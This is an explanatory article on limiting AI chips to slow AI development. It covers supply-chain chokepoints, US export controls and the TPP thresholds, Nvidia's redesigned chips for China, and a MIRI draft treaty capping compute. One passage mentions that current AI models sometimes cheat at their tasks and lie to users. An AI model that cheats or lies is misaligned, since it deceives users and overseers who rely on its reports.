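# Restricting AI chips to slow AI development, and what happens when the restrictions are evaded

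## What AI chips are and where they can be controlled

AI chips are processors designed for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run modern AI systems. The best known is the H100, which the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022. Only a few companies can make such chips, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, needs very large numbers of them. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want to control AI development by limiting who may make, buy or run the chips. Some of them want to slow AI everywhere, while others want to hold back one country, as the United States has tried to do with China since October 2022. Whether either plan works depends on how many chips get past the rules and how governments respond.

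Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which use long lists of numbers called weights to turn an input into an output through repeated multiplication and addition. To train one, a developer feeds it examples, measures its error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many millions of times. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Graphics chips for video games already worked this way, and AI researchers began using them.

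Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. A hundred chips supply too little of it for the largest training runs. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 nearly 1,600 years, a hundred of them about 16 years, and 20,000 of them about 29 days. In practice it would take a good deal longer, because chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

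AI chips differ a lot in speed, so the research group Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). The unit is based on specifications on paper, and most of the sales estimates behind it are ranges whose high end is about twice the low end. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI compute sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which draw about twice as much power as New York City (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* separately estimates roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer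 than 4 million of those, so a frontier developer that runs short can bid for many chips that others hold.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to ration any of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the best target because of four properties.

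Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building with permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot share the same computing time. Neither is true of a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while talent has no good unit of measurement. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with one or two firms dominating several of the steps. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none.

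The argument is about feasibility, and the paper's many co-authors disagree about which controls, if any, would be wise. The argument also fits clusters better than single chips, because satellite images can show a data centre but not a crate of servers. Even for clusters, Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could build underground or inside another industrial site, and that a picture of a building cannot show whether the machines inside are training an AI model. They also concede that detection would get harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many sites.

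### The supply chain, step by step

The chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It sold 48 of them in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Such a small number is easy to track. Restricting these machines can stop a country from opening new leading-edge fabs (chip factories), but it works slowly, because machines already delivered keep working for years unless the rule also cuts off maintenance. Older machines are another gap. In 2025, 33% of ASML's tools by unit went to China, for fabs that run older processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Some analysts think that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less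 efficiently.

Fabs are the next point at which AI chips can be controlled. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs, and its share of that business reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce. That figure covers all kinds of chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is even higher, and Sastry and colleagues credited it with making the large majority of them. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026), an analysis for the market researcher IDC, lists Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among the customers for advanced fabs and describes TSMC's 3-nanometre lines as continuously full. A limit on wafers at this stage would constrain almost every designer of AI chips at once, which makes fabs the natural place to cap world supply. However,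 a limit that China did not join would not cover SMIC, China's largest foundry, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC is closing in on Samsung.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, supply practically all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so supply has become somewhat less concentrated. If South Korea and the United States withheld the memory, a country with its own fabs could still make processors but would struggle to make good AI chips.

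Chip designers own the blueprints and sell the finished product. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with 976,000, and AMD and Amazon had a little over 220,000 each. Huawei, the Chinese designer, shipped 132,000, about 3%. Controls at this step can keep particular chips from particular buyers, which is mostly how US rules on chip sales work, but they cannot stop Huawei from selling to Chinese customers. A government could also require designers to add new features to the chips themselves.

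Server makers fit the chips into boards and racks. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the assembly, and American brands such as Dell and Super Micro Computer sell the servers. No firm dominates this step the way ASML dominates its own, and a server may pass through several resellers before it reaches its user. Rules at this step could require sellers to check who the final customer is and where the servers end up. Such checks are needed. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts.

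The chips end up in data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. These companies rent much of it out, so controls on data centres can also reach people who use chips without owning them. A government can require the owners to identify their customers, report very large computing jobs or refuse service to certain customers. But it has to know who the owners are, and the remaining 29% of compute is spread over many smaller owners in many countries.

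### Three kinds of restriction

Proposals to restrict AI chips come in three kinds. A supply cap limits, for everyone, how many powerful AI chips may be made or how powerful they may be. An export control requires a licence to send listed goods to listed countries or buyers. A rule on built-in controls would allow a powerful chip only if the chip or its firmware can report on, limit or stop the chip's use.

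Only export controls exist at scale. No government has imposed a supply cap, and the stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Built-in controls are at an early stage. The most developed kind is location verification, which gives evidence of where a chip is. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, covers a little over 100,000 processors, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports. Even if each had the computing power of four H100s, they would make up about 2% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory, as a condition of sale rather than a legal requirement,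 for smaller cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds".

The Chip Security Act would require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. The same package contains the Match Act, which targets the lithography step and aims to bring Dutch and Japanese toolmakers under tighter limits on sales to China. Neither had passed at that point. The Chip Security Act may require less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who says she has no legal training, quotes a March 2026 draft that counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", so the Commerce Department could satisfy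 the act without any change to the chips.

An export control need not be a ban, since the licensing office decides how strict it is. Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to send China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. That month, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a separate review of each application. Reuters reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

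Export controls also differ from a supply cap because they change who has the compute without changing the total amount, at least in the short run. While TSMC's most advanced production lines are full, a chip that a Chinese laboratory may not buy goes to someone else, often an American competitor. Most of the evidence on chip restrictions comes from the US controls on China, so it is more direct evidence about slowing a rival than about slowing AI as a whole.

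### What counts as evasion

Evasion means obtaining compute that a control was meant to deny, whether lawfully or unlawfully. In diversion, which is unlawful, a buyer declares one destination and the chips go on to a forbidden one. Lawful workarounds comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose. After the first US controls of 2022, Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the performance limits and sold them to China until Washington tightened the limits a year later. Another workaround is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips located in, say, Malaysia. A proposal in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

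Until November 2026, a company in Singapore could buy advanced AI chips for its own data centres without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers, but sending the same chips on to China was illegal throughout. Reuters reports that investigators have spent more than two years trying to establish whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, sent chips to China. The United States has now put the company on a trade blacklist.

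The boundary between legal and illegal sales also changes over time. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and two other countries, and it restricted sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese firms. Six months earlier, according to Quartz (2026), it had issued guidance that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too, and said that this had been the rule since 2023. Estimates of illegal evasion therefore depend on which month's rules are used.

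Evasion would look different under the other two kinds of restriction. A government could get around a supply cap by running an undeclared fab, and the owner of a chip with built-in controls could tamper with its firmware or fake its location signal.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to do, because they answer four questions differently. The first is how much a chip shortage slows frontier AI, given that developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. If it hardly slows frontier AI at all, no restriction is worthwhile. The second is how much evasion there is, and the third is what an evader gains by it. Ten thousand smuggled chips matter little against rivals who own millions, but under a strict world cap they could put a cheat near the front. The fourth is whether a state that finds others evading its rules will tighten them or relax them. Someone who expects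 it to tighten them can tolerate some evasion for a few years, while someone who expects it to relax them has reason to doubt that the control will last.

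## The case for capping the world's supply of powerful chips

The idea of slowing AI by limiting everyone's chips predates the chips now in dispute. In a paper that he revised between 2009 and 2012, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed making it illegal to build faster processors, which would starve any artificial intelligence of computing power. He saw little hope in banning the software, because he thought that once the field got close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could complete it. Developing a new generation of chips, however, takes large teams, a lot of money and extremely precise machinery. Berglas compared chips to plutonium, which governments control because it is very hard to make and an atomic bomb is relatively easy to build for someone who has it.

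Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) develops the same idea at much greater length. Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, found Berglas's proposal only after finishing his own essay and quotes it in a note. Moore's law is the long-running trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years, which makes computing steadily cheaper. Branwen asked whether governments could deliberately slow that trend.

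### Branwen's argument, link by link

The first step in Branwen's argument is that AI depends on progress in hardware. He was mostly thinking of brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. The estimates he cites for the computing speed this would need run from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second, depending on how fine the simulation has to be. The low figure is the rated speed of about 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the high one is far beyond any machine. He thought that AI designed from scratch might need much less if someone found efficient algorithms, so he expected slower hardware to delay emulation more than designed AI. This part of his argument has become stronger since he made it, because the AI that arrived was designed rather than emulated and still needs enormous amounts of compute.

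Fabs are also few and costly. Twenty manufacturers could make chips on the old 130-nanometre process, but only five could at 20 to 22 nanometres, the most advanced in 2012. By Branwen's figures, a fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and one of TSMC's plants cost more than $9 billion in 2012. He notes that a later TSMC plant was projected to cost $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars.

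The third link in the argument is that governments can put pressure on these fabs. All the leading fabs were in the United States or allied countries, and governments can withhold research subsidies or regulate or fine the owners. Branwen did not think private groups could exert such pressure. He argued that terrorism would fail because fabs are easy to guard and terrorists almost never achieve their goals.

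Finally, Branwen argued that the savings from scale are far too large for regulation to scatter chip production among many small plants, as it would if big fabs were only slightly cheaper. Manufacturers improve and cut their costs as they make more of a product, and a small fab would never make enough to do the same. If regulation did push production into small plants, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow, which is what the regulators wanted.

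He described two accidents as evidence of how fragile such an industry is. In December 2010, a 0.07-second voltage dip hit a Toshiba memory fab and cut the world's output of that type of memory by 7.5% for the quarter. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck an area with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. The storage company Backblaze found that its cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its pre-flood level and then fell more slowly than it had before the floods.

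The hard-drive case is weaker than it looks, partly because the makers were also merging at the time, until only three were left, and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. One reader objected in 2012 that a price spike after a disaster does not show that manufacturing has become more expensive, and that investors will rebuild as long as they expect a good return. Slowing the industry for good would require something that lowers that expected return year after year, as a permanent legal cap would and a flood does not.

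Branwen's essay is about whether slowing Moore's law is feasible, and he did not claim that anyone should do it. He pointed out that a limit would raise the price of computing for everybody, including people in poor countries, and that delays to economic growth cause deaths. He wrote that justifying a slowdown would require a very solid case, and that he could not make one.

Early assessments of feasibility were discouraging. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level in a wide variety of fields. It listed seven approaches as the most promising, including regulation but not hardware restrictions. According to Branwen, Berglas had by then told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.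 Sotala was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Ten years later, MIRI staff wrote the most detailed plan for controlling the world's AI chips.

### Why slow everyone

Most people who want a worldwide limit today are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, humanity will die out. The policy argument is in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's online supplement, and in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on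 MIRI's technical governance team.

Developers train AI systems by automatically adjusting billions of weights rather than writing the systems' goals by hand, and nobody can yet tell from the weights what a system will try to do in a new situation. Current models sometimes cheat at their tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect harder versions of this problem in systems that are too capable for people to correct. They think a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, and they don't claim to prove that disaster would follow. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

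On this view, holding back one country does little good, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. They also want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because running an AI takes much less hardware than training it, and governments would then have to police far more machines.

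Chips matter to this plan because inspectors can find and count them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls stopping the production of new AI chips "simple", since so few companies are involved. It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. Ordinary consumers would notice little, because AI chips differ from the chips in phones and laptops. The supplement describes its proposals as first-draft ideas from people who are not experts in international law.

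Scher and colleagues list the plan's major drawbacks: the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty.

### What the draft agreement would limit

The draft limits AI mainly by the number of operations a developer may use in training.

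| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report the run beforehand, use only approved methods and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Members prohibit it |
| Further training, above 10²³ operations, of a model older than the agreement | Members prohibit it |

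The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the level at which the 2023 US order, since revoked, required a report. The Chinese company DeepSeek exceeded the ceiling when it used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Besides slowing AI, the treaty would therefore restrict new training to a smaller scale than that of models people can already download. The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

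The chip limit follows from the training limits. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore reach the lower training threshold but would find the upper one impractical.

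A separate article covers new chips. Inspectors would follow each one from the fab through packaging, sale and installation, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand a little for approved uses. This optional limit is the only true supply cap in the draft. Scher and colleagues considered ending production altogether but decided against it, because they think inspectors can keep chips safe to use and that people would lose a lot without the chips.

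The draft includes a version of Berglas's moratorium on faster processors, as a limit on research. Members would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them. They would also restrict research on better training algorithms, because otherwise the number of operations needed for the same result would fall each year, and any fixed limit would gradually stop working.

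### The chips that already exist

A cap on new chips would not restrict the use of existing ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably held less than a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if every fab stopped production tomorrow, those three companies could in principle increase their compute at least fourfold by buying or renting chips from others. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a small part of the total, could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day.

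Waiting for the old chips to wear out could take longer than their typical working life, which Scher and colleagues put at only a few years. Owners often retire chips because better ones have come out, but under a cap on new chips they would have reason to run the old ones until they broke.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. A hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous system is just as dangerous however many monitored chips exist elsewhere. They therefore reject the argument that the old stock hardly matters because new production will soon dwarf it. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

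Their draft therefore gives each member 120 days to find all its clusters above the 16-chip limit and bring them into declared facilities. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors would then check that owners were running existing AI systems and not training new ones. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

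Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Under their assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and a cluster of 100 could do so in about four months.

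So searching for chips cannot strictly enforce the ceiling, and the draft relies on a safety margin instead. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they think models of that size are not dangerous with current algorithms. The margin shrinks if algorithms improve in secret, and research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a data centre.

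Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the existing chips and closing the factories. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to react. If the chips were left intact, that country could start as soon as it threw out the inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that risk to keep present AI services running, but someone who trusts inspections less could reasonably prefer to destroy the chips and close the factories.

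### Countries that stay out or leave

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to a country that refused to join. They would need authorisation to sell it other chips made on 28-nanometre processes, which have been in use for over a decade, or on finer ones. The country could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues say that members could end this too. Members could keep their AI chips and continue making them, which Scher and colleagues count on to attract countries that would rather stay out.

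If trade restrictions failed, members could next impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, against members and non-members alike, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Critics of global enforcement find this part especially alarming. Scher and colleagues reply that states already do such things, and point to the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. An escalator clause, which lets members exceed a limit once an outsider has done so, would make no sense in a treaty like this, because the treaty's purpose is to stop anyone from ever building the AI it is meant to prevent.

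Branwen would not have expected anyone to believe such threats. Early in the Cold War, some people urged the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and the American government declined, although the danger was plain. He argued that if the United States would not act then, no state would ever bomb a chip fab to delay AI, and he put his confidence in this at about 100%. The strikes on Iran show that states will sometimes bomb facilities to stop a weapons programme, but Iran, unlike China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

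Two of the draft's production rules guard against a member building up its capacity and then withdrawing. The optional limit on annual output is meant to keep any country from stockpiling chips before it leaves. The council would also have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment unanimously, even between members, after judging the risk that the buyer will withdraw. The rules for selling chips are looser because chips last a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones for much longer.

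The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and each could veto its decisions. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's unanimous consent, so as drafted, either country could block an inspection of itself. The other would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, whose use the draft explicitly encourages, and on informants, to whom members would offer asylum.

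### Could a country build a secret fab?

A secret leading-edge fab seems very unlikely. Branwen described plants that have hundreds of thousands of square feet of clean rooms and draw 55 to 65 megawatts. Putting one underground would add at least 25% to the cost, and perhaps more than 500%. The builder would also need machines that very few firms make, and ASML sells so few EUV machines that it would notice if one went missing. The illegal industries that thrive need far less. Drug makers, for example, use small laboratories and chemistry that is often a century old.

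His other example is more troubling for a supply cap. Counterfeit electronics mostly come from legitimate factories whose managers run extra shifts off the books, and a government that wanted to cheat could try the same at an inspected fab. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to monitor memory, processors, packaging and assembly as well, so that a cheat would have to divert parts at several plants at once.

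A cap would also have to cover slower chips, which Branwen's argument does not address. He asked whether anyone could continue Moore's law in secret, which means making better chips every year. He noted that newer nuclear states have never matched the most advanced American and Russian weapons. North Korea's bombs are small by that standard, but they are still nuclear weapons. Similarly, a country could fall well behind TSMC and still make enough slower chips for a large training run, though it would spend more money and use more electricity. The power use would probably reveal such a project. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a data centre inside a mountain with its own diesel generators, where 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tanker of fuel a day and 200,000 would need 20. Slower chips would need more fuel for the same work.

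But a country that rejects the cap has no reason to hide its fabs. The reader who criticised the hard-drive example in 2012 also said that the likely outcome was the main chip producers never agreeing to stop, rather than a few rogue states building in secret. This reader thought the comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so those states gained by enforcing it. Under a chip cap, the leading producers would have to restrain themselves, and any of them could get ahead by refusing. If the one that refused had nuclear weapons, nobody could safely force it to stop.

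Branwen largely agreed about China. He thought Beijing was very unlikely to join because it depends on economic growth, distrusts international agreements as a Western tool and feels entitled to develop as the West did. He took comfort in how far behind China was in making chips. The designer of its Loongson processors expected to need until about 2031 to catch up with Intel, and Branwen doubted that China could catch up at all if other countries cut off its suppliers.

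That reassurance is now weaker. At its late-2025 shipping rate, Huawei would deliver over 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. The supplement puts the requirement for a frontier training run at roughly 100,000 chips. Other countries could reduce Huawei's output by withholding memory and machinery, but China already has an AI chip industry, so it would not need to build one in secret.

Scher and colleagues deal with this by making China a founder of the treaty with a veto over its decisions. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues expect China to join for the same reason as the United States, which is that its leaders would come to believe superintelligence would kill them too. If both governments believed that, the concentrated supply chain would make it much easier for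 each to check on the other, but the supply chain gives them no reason to believe it. Without China, a worldwide cap would amount to an export control on China, plus a promise by the United States and its allies to limit themselves.

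## The case for denying chips to a rival

Supporters of export controls want to deny China the chips it needs for frontier AI while the United States keeps developing it and stays in the lead.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US Commerce Department, argues at length for denying chips to a rival. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It argued that the first nation to have such AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so controls would help most if they took effect at once. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from the policy it recommended.

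The framework it was defending, a January 2025 rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Two weeks after the submission, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it kept the aim of denying compute to China. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published that November, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to make it harder for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips.

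### Two reasons for wanting a lead

Officials mostly cite military advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help its armed forces surpass those of the United States and its allies. Such models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems. Anthropic adds an economic argument, warning that without controls AI data centres would move abroad, much as the production of solar panels and batteries did.

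The economic argument assumes that the country with the best models benefits most from them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a country can also gain by getting adequate models into wide use sooner. If so, a small lead in frontier AI might be worth little to the economy, though it could still matter a great deal in a war.

The other reason for wanting a lead is to have more time for safety work. A developer with no close competitor can test a system for longer, or hold it back until researchers understand it better. Anthropic's submission warns that adversaries could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it does not propose using any of the American lead to develop AI more slowly.

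A government may want a lead in AI for military advantage or to gain time for safety work. Both reasons support the same export rules, and they conflict only once the lead exists, because taking time for safety uses up some of the lead that a government seeking military advantage would try to lengthen.

### How the rules identify a chip

The United States defines the chips it controls by their performance, since a designer could get around a list of product names by releasing a new model. The definition is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Department's control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints in full. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

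TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Many AI chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives both formats roughly the same score. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The exporter must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, in whichever format gives the highest score.

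The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count. A data-centre chip falls under the control if it fits any row of this table:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
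| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips that fit only the last two rows may qualify for a quicker procedure, in which the exporter notifies the government before shipping. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt below 4,800. These thresholds predate the November 2026 rule, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, does not list new performance thresholds among that rule's main changes.

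Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the chip's density doesn't matter. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832.

By widely reported specifications, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. That is just below the 2,400 in the third row but above 1,600, so the density test applies. The die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. That is just below the 3.2 in the fourth row, so the H20 fits none of the rows.

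Without the density test, a designer could avoid the restrictions by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be about 19, so the second row would cover it. A tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,583, would not be covered, but a buyer would need ten of them, with fast connections between them, to match one H100.

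Later rules use the same unit. The January 2026 policy of case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, is below both limits. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and similar countries more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Running at half their top speed, 750 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. The limit therefore allows companies to train models the size of DeepSeek's V3, but not frontier models.

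### Why a threshold invites redesign

Nvidia quickly found a gap in the original rule of October 2022. The rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. According to the table in Anthropic's submission, Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia cut the speed of the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did much the same to the H100 to make the H800. Both calculated as fast as the originals, but their slower connections made it harder to train one model on many chips.

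In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on connections between chips and added the density test. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800, so Nvidia designed the H20. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that designers made versions that complied with the rules by disabling connections between chips or some of the computing cores. Intel did the same with several of its AI chips.

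Nvidia's second redesign, the H20, lost far more calculating speed than the first. It has only 15% of the H100's speed, so a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to replace one H100. But the H20 kept its fast memory, which the thresholds did not measure and which matters a lot for running a model after training. By Anthropic's figures, Nvidia shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, and Chinese firms ordered another 1.3 million before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. The million shipped in 2024 had the combined calculating speed of about 150,000 H100s, more than the roughly 100,000 chips that the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives for a frontier training run.

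A tighter threshold limits lawful buyers to weaker chips, but a designer who knows the exact limits can always build the best chip they allow. A threshold can also catch chips that nobody meant to control. CSET found that three general-purpose processors from Tachyum, along with Tesla's D1 chip, probably needed a full licence for China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon processors seemed to need the quicker type of licence. It expected more such chips to exceed the threshold as ordinary processors got better at AI calculations.

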